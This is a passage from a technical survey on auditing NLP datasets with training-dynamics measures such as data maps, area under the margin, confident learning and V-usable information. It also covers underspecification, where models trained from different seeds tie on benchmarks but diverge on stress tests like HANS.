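The results for the hard third are less informative than they look, because the hard and ambiguous thirds probably shared many examples. When most of a dataset is easy to learn, the third with the lowest confidence has to include many examples of middling confidence, which often have high variability.

The easy examples were the least useful third. A model trained on the third of WinoGrande with the highest confidence scored 69.4% in distribution and 83.9% out of distribution, both lower than a model trained on a random third. But a model still needs some easy examples. When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained on only the most ambiguous 17% of WinoGrande, accuracy stayed at chance even after several restarts, although a random 17% was enough for the model to learn. When they replaced a tenth of the ambiguous examples with easy ones, the model learned, and its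 in-distribution accuracy exceeded that of a model trained on a random subset of the same size. Replacing too many lowered accuracy again. This is an argument against deleting whatever is easy, as AFLite does, though they left the best balance between easy and ambiguous examples as an open problem.

Selecting the most ambiguous third of a dataset doesn't save computation the first time, because identifying those examples requires training on the whole dataset.

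*Evaluating and Crafting Datasets Effective for Deep Learning With Data Maps* (Bishnu and Gondoputro, 2022), a small student project, reproduced only part of this on SNLI with DistilRoBERTa, a smaller relative of RoBERTa. Training on the ambiguous third gave 88.9% on the test split, close to the 89.8% from training on all the examples. Training on the hard third gave 58.6%, compared with 91.8% in the original study. Bishnu and Gondoputro suspected wrong labels, which may have contributed. But the model reached only 57% even on the hard examples it had trained on, so it may have failed to learn from them, as RoBERTa did with small ambiguous subsets. The project also didn't test the main claim about ambiguous examples, because it treated SNLI's own test split as out-of-distribution, which it isn't.

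### Wrong labels among the hard examples

A gold label may be wrong if a model keeps giving it a low probability despite training on it in every epoch. In one hard-to-learn SNLI pair, the premise describes photographers taking pictures of a girl, the hypothesis describes a photographer taking a picture of a boy, and the gold label is entailment. In a hard WinoGrande example, Jason, unlike Joel, gets into financial trouble because one of them managed his fortune poorly, and the gold label is Joel.

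To test the idea, Swayamdipta and colleagues switched the labels of 1% of WinoGrande's training examples, all from the easy region, and retrained the model. Most of the switched examples then had much lower confidence, and some had higher variability. A simple classifier that used only confidence separated the switched examples from the others perfectly. With only variability, its F1 score was 70. F1 combines the share of errors a method finds with the share of flagged examples that are errors.

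The researchers then applied the confidence classifier to the original labels. It flagged 31 of WinoGrande's 40,000 examples and about 15,000 of SNLI's 500,000 or so. Two of the researchers relabeled a sample from each dataset without seeing the gold labels or the classifier's output. In WinoGrande, 67% of the flagged examples were mislabeled or too ambiguous to label, compared with 13% of the others. In SNLI, the figures were 76% and 4%. (The paper gives the sample as 50 flagged and 50 unflagged examples per dataset, which can't be right for WinoGrande if the classifier flagged only 31.)

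These results show that the flagged examples are worth reading, but they also suggest that the method misses most of the faulty ones. If 13% of WinoGrande's unflagged examples are mislabeled or ambiguous, the classifier missed about 5,000 faulty examples and found about 20. For SNLI, the same arithmetic gives about 11,000 faulty examples among those flagged and 21,000 among the rest. The estimates for unflagged examples are very rough, since 4% of 50 is only two examples. Even so, an auditor who removes the flagged examples can't assume that the remaining labels are right.

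### Other measures from model predictions

Other researchers had used a model's behavior to look for bad examples before Swayamdipta and colleagues did. The alternative methods record different things, and some are designed more directly to separate wrong labels from difficult examples.

In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) counted **forgetting events**, in which a model gets a training example right and then wrong the next time it comes up. Example C has one forgetting event, between the second and third epochs. Example B has none because the model never gets it right, but Toneva and colleagues rank such examples as if they were forgotten infinitely often.

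In MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digit images, 92% of training examples weren't forgotten in any of five runs, compared with 31% in CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. When the researchers gave random labels to 20% of CIFAR-10, the model forgot every mislabeled image at least once, and these images were among the most forgotten. It also often forgot unusual photographs with correct labels, so the number of times an image is forgotten doesn't show whether its label is wrong.

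**Area under the margin.** Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, compared the gold label with its strongest competitor. Before a model produces probabilities, it computes a raw score, or logit, for each label. The margin is the gold label's logit minus the highest logit among the other labels, and the method averages it over T epochs:

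AUM(x, y) = (1/T) Σₜ [ zᵧ(x) − maxₖ≠ᵧ zₖ(x) ]

If a photograph of a bird is labeled "dog", training on it raises its score for "dog", but training on the correctly labeled birds raises its score for "bird", so its margin stays negative for much of training. A photograph of a rare breed of dog also starts with a small margin, but training doesn't raise its score for any other label as much, so "dog" soon scores highest.

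The remaining problem is choosing the margin below which an example counts as mislabeled. In a version of CIFAR-100 with many wrong labels, up to 40% of the correctly labeled images had a negative average margin, so a cutoff of zero would flag them too. Pleiss and colleagues solved this by adding a fake label and assigning it to some randomly chosen examples. Since the fake label is wrong for all of them, their margins show what margins to expect from mislabeled examples in that dataset. The method flags any other example whose margin is below the 99th percentile of the margins in this group. A second run gives the fake label to different examples, so that the first group can be checked too. Removing the flagged 13% of the ordinary CIFAR-100 training data reduced a model's test error by 1.2 points. However, the fake label has to be about as common as the others, so with three labels, as in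 NLI, a quarter of the examples would have to receive it.

**Confident learning.** Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, used only predictions on examples that the model had not trained on. Cross-validation provides these: the auditor splits the data into parts and predicts the labels of each part with a model trained on the others. Each label j then gets its own threshold,

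tⱼ = the average probability of label j over all examples with gold label j.

If an example has gold label i, but the probability of another label j reaches j's threshold, tⱼ, the method treats the example as a likely j that was mislabeled as i. When several labels reach their thresholds, the method chooses the most probable one. Suppose the threshold for "neutral" is 0.6. An example labeled "entailment" with a neutral probability of 0.62 and an entailment probability well below its own threshold would count as a neutral example with the wrong label. Separate thresholds help because models are often more confident about some labels than others.

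The counts also show which labels people confuse. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 645 images of missiles in ImageNet were labeled "projectile", a broader class. Their theory assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true label, so every image of a leopard is equally likely to be labeled a jaguar. This assumption is questionable for NLI, where some sentence pairs are much easier to misread than others.

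**V-usable information.** Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, asked how much an input helps a given kind of model to predict the label. V stands for the family of models, such as every version of BERT that further training could produce. The auditor trains one model, g′, on the ordinary data and another, g, on the same labels with blank inputs, so that g can learn only how common each label is. For a held-out example, the pointwise V-information is

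PVI(x → y) = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y),

where g′[x](y) and g[∅](y) are the probabilities that the two models give to the gold label. If three labels are equally common, g gives each a probability of 1/3. An example whose gold label gets 0.9 from g′ then has a PVI of 1.4 bits, and one whose gold label gets 0.05 has −2.7 bits. A negative value means that the model would have done better on that example without reading it, and one possible reason is a wrong label. Among the lowest-scoring examples in CoLA, a test of grammar, was "Cynthia chewed." with the label "ungrammatical".

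The average PVI over a dataset is its V-usable information, which can be used to compare datasets or parts of the input on one scale. For BERT, SNLI examples contained an average of about 1.1 to 1.3 bits, depending on the label. Shuffling the words only reduced this to 1.0 to 1.2 bits, so word order mattered little. The hypothesis alone provided 0.55 to 0.59 bits, about half of the total, and the premise alone provided almost nothing. This agrees with the partial-input baselines and also measures how much of the usable information is in the hypothesis.

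PVI scores were stable on SNLI, with correlations above 0.85 between random seeds and above 0.80 between models. On CoLA, which contains less information that the models can use, the correlations between models were only 0.40 to 0.65. The list of suspicious examples in a dataset like CoLA therefore depends a good deal on which model the auditor picks.

The measures also differ in whether the model has to train on the examples it scores, which matters for benchmarks that contain only test items:

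| Method | What it measures for each example | Does the model train on the example? |
|---|---|---|
| Data map | Mean and spread of the gold label's probability across epochs | Yes |
| Forgetting events | How often a right prediction turns wrong | Yes |
| Area under the margin | Average lead of the gold label's logit over the next best | Yes |
| Confident learning | Whether another label reaches its own threshold | No |
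| Pointwise V-information | Bits that the input adds to predicting the gold label | No |

### How well these methods find real errors

Switching labels at random produces errors that are easy to find. Human errors are harder to find because people tend to make mistakes where the right answer is unclear, and often repeat the same mistake. *Annotation Error Detection* (2022) compared 18 methods on nine datasets, some with random errors and some with errors or disagreements from real annotators. For methods that rank examples by how suspicious their labels are, it used average precision, which is 1 if every error ranks above every correct label and roughly equals the error rate if the ranking is random.

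Ranking examples by data-map confidence to find wrong labels scored 0.98 on ATIS, a set of travel queries with randomly changed labels. It scored 0.14 on CoNLL-2003, where the errors were made by annotators marking names in news articles. Just under 5% of the labels were wrong in both datasets, so the error rate does not explain the difference. The tasks also differ, but random errors were easier to find with most methods. The perfect result in the label-switching test on WinoGrande is therefore a poor guide to performance on real mistakes, especially as all the switched examples came from the easy region.

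The comparison also raises doubts about how much the history of training adds. A simpler method, which uses the gold label's probability from one model that did not train on the example, ranked errors better than data-map confidence on all six datasets with human errors or disagreements. The margin ranged from small (0.17 against 0.14 on CoNLL-2003) to large (0.68 against 0.35 on a set of flight queries). The data map's advantage is that it needs only one training run, whereas the simpler method needed ten.

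Mistakes that annotators make consistently are the hardest to find. In CoNLL-2003, annotators sometimes marked sports teams as places and sometimes as organizations. When such a mistake is common, the model learns it and gives the wrong gold label a high probability. Of the 293 errors in the corpus, 165 were found by fewer than a quarter of the methods, and about three quarters of those were inconsistencies of this kind. Data-map confidence caught 5% of these hard inconsistencies, compared with 66% of the plainly wrong labels that most methods found. An auditor can't assume the easy-to-learn region is clean, because systematic mistakes will end up there. Examples with artifacts tend to end up there too, because artifacts make gold labels easy to predict.

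Another difficulty is that some examples have more than one reasonable label. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether automatic methods can distinguish errors from reasonable disagreement. Four annotators labeled 500 MultiNLI items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, and explained every label they chose. At least a month later, they judged all the explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written each one. A label counted as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation. By this standard, 129 of the 878 labels were errors.

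Data maps and a related method that uses training dynamics were much worse at finding these errors than people or language models. GPT-4 (2023) was the best automatic method but still fell short of people. The items came from a pool selected for disagreement, so the test is harder than an ordinary dataset, but it covers the cases where an auditor most needs help. Confident learning has a similar problem with images. In *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021), the errors it flagged in CIFAR-10 did not match the ones people recognized.

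### Hard examples that are valid

Low confidence can also mean that the label is right but the model can't do what the example requires. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) found that this was the usual reason for low confidence in VQA-2, a standard dataset for visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about a picture. On a map of VQA-2, 25% to 30% of the training examples were in the hard-to-learn region, far more than wrong labels could explain.

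Karamcheti and colleagues read random samples of 100 hard examples and found that every one belonged to a recognizable group. In VQA-2, some questions asked the model to read text in the picture ("What is the word on the wall?"), and others needed outside knowledge, such as what a symbol on a car's hood stands for. In a second dataset, GQA, some questions needed several steps of reasoning, and others were underspecified, such as "What is on the shelf?" for a shelf with several things on it. They call these groups collective outliers because each example looks ordinary alone but the group differs from the rest of the data.

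Repairing VQA-2 by deleting its hard region would remove the questions about reading text, leaving a benchmark that tests a narrower ability. In GQA, however, the vague questions about shelves are a real fault. Both kinds of question have low confidence and low variability, so someone has to read them to decide which to keep.

Active learning, in which a model picks the examples that people label next, usually needs fewer labels than random selection. But when Karamcheti and colleagues tried eight active learning methods with five models on four datasets, none reliably beat random selection. The methods kept choosing collective outliers, which the models then failed to learn. After the researchers removed the half of the available examples with the lowest product of confidence and variability, active learning needed only a third to a half as many labels as random selection. They regarded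 this as a diagnosis rather than a recommendation, because examples like those removed will come up in any open-ended task.

Which examples are hard also depends on the model. When Swayamdipta and colleagues mapped WinoGrande with BERT instead of RoBERTa, the map had the same overall shape, but some examples were in different regions. On SNLI, a model that only counted words produced a map with less distinct regions. Many of VQA-2's hard questions would presumably be easy for a model that could read text in pictures. A map from 2020 therefore shows how RoBERTa learned a dataset, and an auditor who wants to know which examples are hard for today's models has to make a new one.

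The name "ambiguous" can mislead. It means that the model's probability for the gold label moved up and down during training, not that readers would find the example unclear. Swayamdipta and colleagues checked this on SNLI's development set, where five people labeled each item. The labelers agreed more on items with high confidence than on items with low confidence. Among items with similar confidence, variability added little information about whether the labelers agreed. An auditor looking for unclear wording should therefore start with low-confidence examples rather than the ambiguous region.

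Swayamdipta and colleagues interpret confidence as a sign of uncertainty in the example itself and variability as a sign of the model's own uncertainty. To test this, they recomputed both measures by repeating each prediction many times with random parts of the trained network switched off. The new measures correlated modestly with the originals, at about 0.45 for confidence and 0.39 for variability. This gives the interpretation some support, but a single example's position on the map is weak evidence about why the model found it difficult.

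### Test items and preference data

The original maps describe training data, but an auditor usually wants to check the test items, and many current benchmarks have no training split. Swayamdipta and colleagues mapped SNLI's development set by training a model on the training and development data together. This works for any labeled items that come with a large training set, provided that nobody later uses that model's score on those items. PVI doesn't require training the model on the items it scores, but it still needs training data from the same source.

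If a benchmark has only test items, an auditor can compare many finished models instead of many training epochs of one model. *CARTE* (2026), a benchmark of knowledge about France, defines a question's difficulty by how many of 32 open-weight models answer it correctly. Of its 3,173 questions, 190 were "suspiciously hard", meaning more than 90% of the models got them wrong. Volunteers reviewed these again and researched the answers. They confirmed 149 and rejected 41, mostly because official statistics conflicted or several answers were defensible. So about a fifth of the hardest questions were faulty, even though people had already reviewed the set once. As with VQA-2, most of the hard questions were valid, and deleting all 190 would have made the benchmark easier without making it much more accurate.

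Item response theory develops this approach further by estimating item difficulty and model ability together. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) describes a whole benchmark as a distribution of items over difficulty levels, which can reveal levels that the benchmark barely covers.

Another adaptation applies to preference data, which developers use to train language models to give answers that people like. Each example has an instruction, several responses, and labels that say which response is better. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, kept the two axes but changed what they measure. An automatic method gives every response a score s. The vertical axis is the mean score of an example's n responses, and the horizontal axis is their variance:

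μ = (1/n) Σ sᵢ and σ² = (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − μ)²

The scores can come from an AI judge, a reward model (a model trained to predict human preferences), or a comparison with a GPT-4o answer. Making the map therefore requires no training on the dataset and no preference labels.

Lee and colleagues set aside the third of the examples with the highest variance and split the rest into a high-quality and a low-quality third. They trained the language model LLaMA-3-8B on each third. With the training method SimPO, the high-quality third gave a win rate of 25.2% on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. Training on all the data gave 17.5%, and training on a random third gave 4.9%. With DPO, a more common training method, the high-quality third did slightly worse than all the data (17.7% against 18.2%). With a different model and DPO, it did slightly worse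 than a random third, and on a second dataset the differences were very small. The large gain therefore depends on the training method, the model and the dataset.

High-variability examples were the best region in *Dataset Cartography* and are often the worst on the Alignment Data Map. These results don't conflict, because the two maps define variability differently. In *Dataset Cartography*, high variability means that the model's prediction for an example kept changing during training. On the Alignment Data Map, it means that the responses to one instruction differ greatly in quality, so the better one is obvious and the model has little to learn from comparing them.

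Lee and colleagues also use the scores to look for wrong preference labels. For each example, they compute the cosine similarity between the annotators' ratings and the automatic scores and treat a low value as a warning. Cosine similarity doesn't subtract the averages, so it can be high even when the ratings and scores rank the responses in opposite orders. For example, if two responses have automatic scores of 0.9 and 0.8 but human ratings of 4 and 5, the similarity is still 0.99.

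## Underspecification: equal test scores, different behaviour

Training a model twice on the same data usually gives two models with almost the same benchmark score, but they can behave very differently on other inputs. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, argued that this is a major reason models fail in real use. A training pipeline (the model design, training data and training procedure) is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source but behave differently elsewhere.

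R(f) is the expected error of a model f on data from the training source, and the near-optimal set F* contains every model the pipeline could return whose R(f) is close to the lowest possible. A held-out test estimates R(f), so it can rule out models outside F* but gives no reason to prefer one member of F* over another. D'Amour and colleagues compare this to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations, which has many solutions that fit equally well.

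### Two features that always agree

Suppose a company trains a model to pick out urgent messages. In its data, every urgent message mentions a deadline and has a red flag, and no other message has either. One model might rely only on deadlines and another only on flags. Both would score 100% on the training data and on any held-out test from the same source. More data from that source wouldn't help the company choose between them, because the two features would appear together there too.

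The company then uses the model in a new office, where the two features agree in only 70% of messages and urgency still depends on the deadline. The deadline model still scores 100%, but the flag model scores 70%. The random seed may determine which model the company has. This number sets the model's starting weights and the order of its training examples.

This can happen even when the model has exactly the right form. D'Amour and colleagues simulated an epidemic with a standard model in which β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, cases grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early data can determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 5 and β = 0.15 with D = 20 both give growth of 0.1 per day. But about 6% of the population is infectious at the peak in the first case, and about 30% in the second. The fitted values depended on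 where the fitting procedure started.

Underspecification is different from three other problems:

- **Structural failure** occurs when the training data reward the wrong feature. If the company's labelers had followed the flag whenever it conflicted with the deadline, the most accurate model on its data would use the flag, and every training run would tend to learn the same fault. D'Amour and colleagues cite a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious ones.
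- **Overfitting** occurs when a model learns details of its training examples that don't carry over to new examples from the same source. A held-out test reveals this, because the model's score drops.
- **An underspecified item** has wording that leaves the required answer open. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), for instance, is about programming tasks with incomplete descriptions, not about training pipelines.

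MultiNLI shows why a held-out test can miss a shortcut. The rule that a premise entails any hypothesis made only from its words is wrong for 261 training pairs, fewer than 0.1% of the total. At that rate, a test set of 9,815 items would contain six or seven exceptions. A model that followed the rule would get them all wrong but lose less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy.

### Rashomon sets and predictive multiplicity

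Statisticians studied sets of equally good models before D'Amour and colleagues did. Such a set is known as a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) credits the idea to Leo Breiman's work of 2001 and defines the set relative to a reference model f₀ with satisfactory performance. In symbols,

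R(ε) = { f ∈ F : err(f) ≤ err(f₀) + ε },

where F is the class of models under consideration, err is the error on a test set, and ε is the difference in error that the user is willing to ignore. The right ε depends on the application. A difference of half a point may not matter for sorting messages but could matter for detecting a disease.

Predictive multiplicity means that models in this set give conflicting predictions for the same input. Two models that are each 90% accurate can disagree on up to 20% of items if they make their errors on different ones. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) distinguishes this from the Rashomon effect, in which models make the same predictions for different reasons. The deadline and flag models show the Rashomon effect on the company's original data and predictive multiplicity in the new office, so an auditor who counted disagreements only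 on the original test set would find none.

Researchers can't list every near-optimal version of a large neural network, so they usually train the same design many times and study the resulting models. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that this method finds only the models that the chosen training procedures can reach. Large differences in behaviour between runs are good evidence of underspecification, but small differences don't rule it out.

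### Stress tests, and why the spread matters

A stress test checks a particular behavior that the ordinary test set does not. D'Amour and colleagues use three kinds:

- A stratified test divides ordinary test data into groups and compares a model's performance across them. For a model that diagnoses skin conditions, the groups might be skin types.
- A shifted test changes the distribution of the inputs in a specific way and measures average performance. The change might be spelling errors, a new camera or, as in HANS, hypotheses that reuse the words of the premise.
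- A contrastive test compares a model's outputs on matched versions of one input. The contrast sets and CheckList's invariance tests in the section on artifacts are of this kind.

The sign of underspecification is that models from the same pipeline have equal scores on the ordinary test but very different scores on a stress test. This also shows that the fault behind the low scores is avoidable, since some runs avoided it. A low stress-test score isn't enough evidence by itself. If every model loses 20 points, the new items may simply be harder, or every model may have learned the same fault from the training data.

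D'Amour and colleagues check three things before they attribute a spread to underspecification. The spread has to be large compared with the differences on the ordinary test or between model designs. The ordinary score should be a poor predictor of the stress-test score, because otherwise the models were not really tied. The models should also differ systematically, not just through chance errors on a few items. With the skin-condition models, for example, accuracy on skin types II and IV seemed to vary more between runs than overall accuracy did. Chance could easily explain the variation for type II (437 cases, p = 0.29) but was a less likely explanation for type IV (798 cases, p = 0.03). D'Amour and colleagues treat these figures as exploratory.

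### A hundred versions of BERT

The best-known demonstration in NLP came shortly before D'Amour and colleagues' paper. BERT is first pretrained on a large body of general text, then fine-tuned on labeled examples of one task. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned one pretrained BERT 100 times on MultiNLI, changing only the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final layer.

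All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI, and any two agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average. On HANS, the models were nearly always right when the word-overlap rule gave the correct answer. The table shows their accuracy on five types of pair where the rule fails because the premise doesn't entail the hypothesis.

| Type of pair | Premise and hypothesis | Lowest (%) | Mean (%) | Highest (%) |
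|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | "The doctor visited the lawyer." "The lawyer visited the doctor." | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| Prepositional phrase | "The tourist by the manager saw the artists." "The artists saw the manager." | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| Relative clause | "The actors saw the author who the judge advised." "The author saw the judge." | 9 | 33 | 67 |
| Conjunction | "The doctors saw the athlete and the judge." "The athlete saw the judge." | 12 | 45 | 72 |
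| Passive | "The student was stopped by the doctor." "The student stopped the doctor." | 0 | 1 | 4 |

A researcher who trained only one of these models could have concluded that BERT ignores word order completely, or that it usually detects when subject and object are swapped. But a pipeline that is underspecified for one behavior can be consistent on another. All 100 models failed on the passive sentences, so any single run would have led to the right conclusion about how this way of fine-tuning BERT handles them.

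McCoy and colleagues suggest that training has many local minima, which are settings of the weights that no small change improves, and that nothing in the procedure favors the ones that handle grammar well. Later work, described in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), supports a version of this explanation. Sorting the 100 models by their scores on word-overlap pairs gives almost the same two groups as sorting them by the region of weight space where they ended up. The groups seem to use different strategies, so the spread in scores is not just random error around one strategy.

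### Changing the pretraining seed as well

McCoy and colleagues started every run from the same pretrained BERT. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained a larger, 340-million-parameter BERT five times from different seeds and fine-tuned each one 20 times. The 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the matched half of MultiNLI. The researchers then tested the models on HANS and on stress tests from an earlier study, most of which make small changes to MultiNLI items.

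On most of these tests, scores varied much more than on MultiNLI, and the pretraining seed often made a systematic difference even after fine-tuning. The next table shows how well a model's rank on MultiNLI predicted its rank on each stress test. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings were identical, and 0 means they were unrelated.

| Stress test | What it does | Rank correlation with MultiNLI | 95% interval |
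|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | Replaces a word with its opposite | 0.05 | −0.16 to 0.26 |
| HANS | Reuses the premise's words in the hypothesis | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Word overlap | Adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis | 0.08 | −0.13 to 0.28 |
| Negation | Adds an irrelevant phrase containing "not" | 0.17 | −0.04 to 0.36 |
| Numerical reasoning | Asks about quantities | 0.18 | −0.03 to 0.38 |
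| Length mismatch | Makes the premise much longer | 0.33 | 0.13 to 0.50 |
| Spelling errors | Misspells words | 0.40 | 0.21 to 0.56 |

Choosing the model with the best MultiNLI score would therefore have done almost nothing to find one that does well on HANS, though it would have helped somewhat to find one that handles spelling errors. These correlations apply only to models whose MultiNLI scores are within one percentage point of each other, where the ranking is partly chance. They don't show that a model scoring 90% on MultiNLI is no better on HANS than one scoring 60%. Results on different stress tests were also only weakly correlated, so a model that passes one may well fail another.

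D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern with gender stereotypes. They fine-tuned the five versions of BERT to rate how similar two sentences are. The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. For each of a list of professions, the researchers then computed a difference such as

s(woman, doctor) − s(man, doctor),

where s(woman, doctor) is the model's similarity rating for "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking". The difference should be about zero if the model doesn't associate the profession with either gender. They compared these differences with the share of women in each profession in US labor statistics. The correlation was 0.3 for some models and as high as 0.7 for others. In a second task, where a model decides which person a pronoun refers to, accuracy was between 96.0% and 96.5%, while the correlation with the labor statistics ranged from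 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier research had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of model, so changing the seed mattered about as much as changing the type of model.

StereoSet measures stereotypes in a pretrained model without any fine-tuning. Its overall score combines how often the model ranks a sensible completion above a nonsensical one with how evenly it splits between ranking stereotyped and unstereotyped completions higher. The five versions of BERT differed by up to 3.35 points, more than the spread across the top six models on StereoSet's leaderboard in October 2020. Those six models had different designs, sizes and training data. The five BERT versions varied less in how often they ranked sensible text higher, which is close to what pretraining rewards, than in how often they ranked stereotypes higher.

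### MultiBERTs: one model or the way of training it

Five pretraining runs are too few to judge easily how much pretraining matters. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) released 25 versions of the smaller BERT that differ only in pretraining seed. They distinguish an artifact, meaning one particular trained model, from the procedure that produced it. (Annotation artifacts in datasets are a different sense of the word.) A claim that BERT's design causes some behavior is about the procedure, but most research on BERT had tested a single released model.

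In their main example, Sellam and colleagues measured gender bias in pronoun resolution with Winogender, a set of 720 sentences about 60 occupations. Accuracy was fairly stable across the 25 seeds, at 62.6% with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, but the correlation between the models' gender associations and labor statistics ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. They then continued training each model on text with some gendered pronouns swapped, which is meant to weaken the stereotypes. This lowered the average correlation from 0.42 to 0.26. But the ranges before and after overlapped, so someone comparing two models with different seeds could have concluded that the method makes bias worse.

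Their statistical method, the Multi-Bootstrap, takes both the choice of seeds and the choice of test items into account:

1. Draw 25 models at random from the 25 available, allowing repeats.
2. Draw a new test set of the original size in the same way from the original items.
3. Compute the average result for these models on these items.
4. Repeat many times. The spread of the averages shows how uncertain the original result is.

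To compare two methods that start from the same pretrained models, the researcher uses the same draws for both. Under this procedure, chance alone was very unlikely to produce the observed reduction in bias (p = 0.001). Sellam and colleagues also tested whether using the swapped text from the start of pretraining reduced bias further. It seemed to when they resampled only the seeds (p = 0.005), but the evidence was weak when they also resampled the occupations (p = 0.132).

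### From repeated runs to a general claim

The case against judging a training method by one model has four steps:

1. Many models that a pipeline could return have almost the same score on the held-out test.
2. Some of these models differ in behavior that matters for their use.
3. The pipeline selects one of them for reasons unrelated to that behavior, such as the random seed.
4. Therefore, one model's stress-test result does not establish how its architecture or training method generally behaves.

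The first step is easy to check and holds for all the BERT experiments above. Good evidence also supports the third step, because very small sources of randomness are enough to change the outcome. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the standard deviation of the final loss, a measure of prediction error, was about 0.008 across runs of a 300-million-parameter model. Changing only the starting weights or only the order of the data produced nearly as much variation as changing both. Most disputes are about the second step.

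The conclusion also has a limited scope. Someone who plans to use a particular released model can stress-test it, and the result is valid for that model regardless of how many others the pipeline might have produced. The problem arises when people apply the result to a retrained version or use it to claim that one training method is safer or more robust than another. Researchers often take this risk. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) cites a review of 85 NLP papers in which more than half used seeds in potentially risky ways and 24 used a single fixed seed.

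If the conclusion is right, though, some faults can be fixed without lowering the ordinary test score. Removing a shortcut lowers that score when the failure is structural, but when the cause is underspecification, a developer can look for a better model among those with equal scores. D'Amour and colleagues studied a model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records and found that shifting the time of day in the records changed its predictions, to an extent that varied between runs. A version trained without the time stamps was just as accurate on ordinary test data. Averaging many models is less reliable, because the average includes the models with the fault.

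### Do the stress tests exaggerate the problem?

Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, looked for the reason why scores on some stress tests vary so much. Let cᵢ be 1 if a model gets item i right and 0 if it gets it wrong. Over many training runs, the variance of accuracy on n items is

Var(accuracy) = (1/n²) [ Σᵢ Var(cᵢ) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cov(cᵢ, cⱼ) ].

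The first sum comes from each item separately, and the second from items whose results change together. Suppose a test has 1,000 items and each is answered correctly in half of the runs. The standard deviation of the score is 1.6 percentage points if the items are independent, but 50 points if each run gets either all of them right or all of them wrong.

Zhou and colleagues found that the second sum was the main source of the instability. HANS is built from templates, so many of its sentences are nearly identical, and a model that misreads one tends to misread the rest. A wide spread on one type of HANS pair is therefore closer to one difference in behavior measured many times than to many separate ones, so it is a poor estimate of how much two models would differ on varied text. But it supports the view that the models differ systematically, since independent errors would mostly cancel out.

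The spread also depends on how finely a researcher divides the test. Over ten runs, Zhou and colleagues found a gap of only about 4 points in overall HANS scores, which average over many types of sentence. McCoy and colleagues found a gap of 66 points on one type, sentences with swapped subjects and objects.

Another objection is that some stress tests have little to do with what users need. Few people add "and true is true" to their sentences, and a model that this phrase confuses may still be useful. A failure to distinguish "The doctor visited the lawyer" from "The lawyer visited the doctor" is harder to dismiss. D'Amour and colleagues accept that the relevant tests depend on the application and recommend building tests for each use rather than standardizing on a fixed set. A spread in stress-test results is a reason for concern only if someone can explain why the behavior matters.

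The stress test may also be unreliable. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) found large differences between seeds on tests of gender bias, but they suspect the tests caused these differences, because some of the tests are small or contain poor items. The same problem could affect the BERT results on gender. D'Amour and colleagues partly address this concern by examining which ratings differed most between 20 fine-tunings of one BERT. Models at opposite extremes of the main pattern of disagreement differed in whether they treated pairs such as "man" and "nurse" as contradictory, which random error would be unlikely to produce.

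### Does the problem shrink in larger models?

BERT is tiny by current standards, and fine-tuning it on one dataset may exaggerate the effect. Larger models learn from far more text, which should contain more cases where a shortcut fails. The evidence on whether scale reduces the effect is mixed and thin. Repeating the training of a large model is expensive, and *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare even for fine-tuning. The largest models that van der Wal and colleagues list as having been pretrained repeatedly are ten Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters each, which are not public.

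Van der Wal and colleagues studied 50 pretraining runs, ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was mostly stable at each size, but the seeds agreed only moderately on individual questions, with a kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of this disagreement probably comes from guessing, since these models are weak.

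*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) used the same family of models to compare next-word probabilities across seeds. Late in training, the larger models became more alike across seeds, while the smallest hardly did. This supports the idea that scale reduces the problem. But the models converged on common words and ended up further apart on rare ones than they had started. If larger models follow this pattern, their seeds may agree on ordinary text and still differ on the unusual inputs used in stress tests.

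Larger models aren't always more stable to fine-tune. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a small dataset. After removing the variation due to the limited test set, it estimated the standard deviation of accuracy at 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one.

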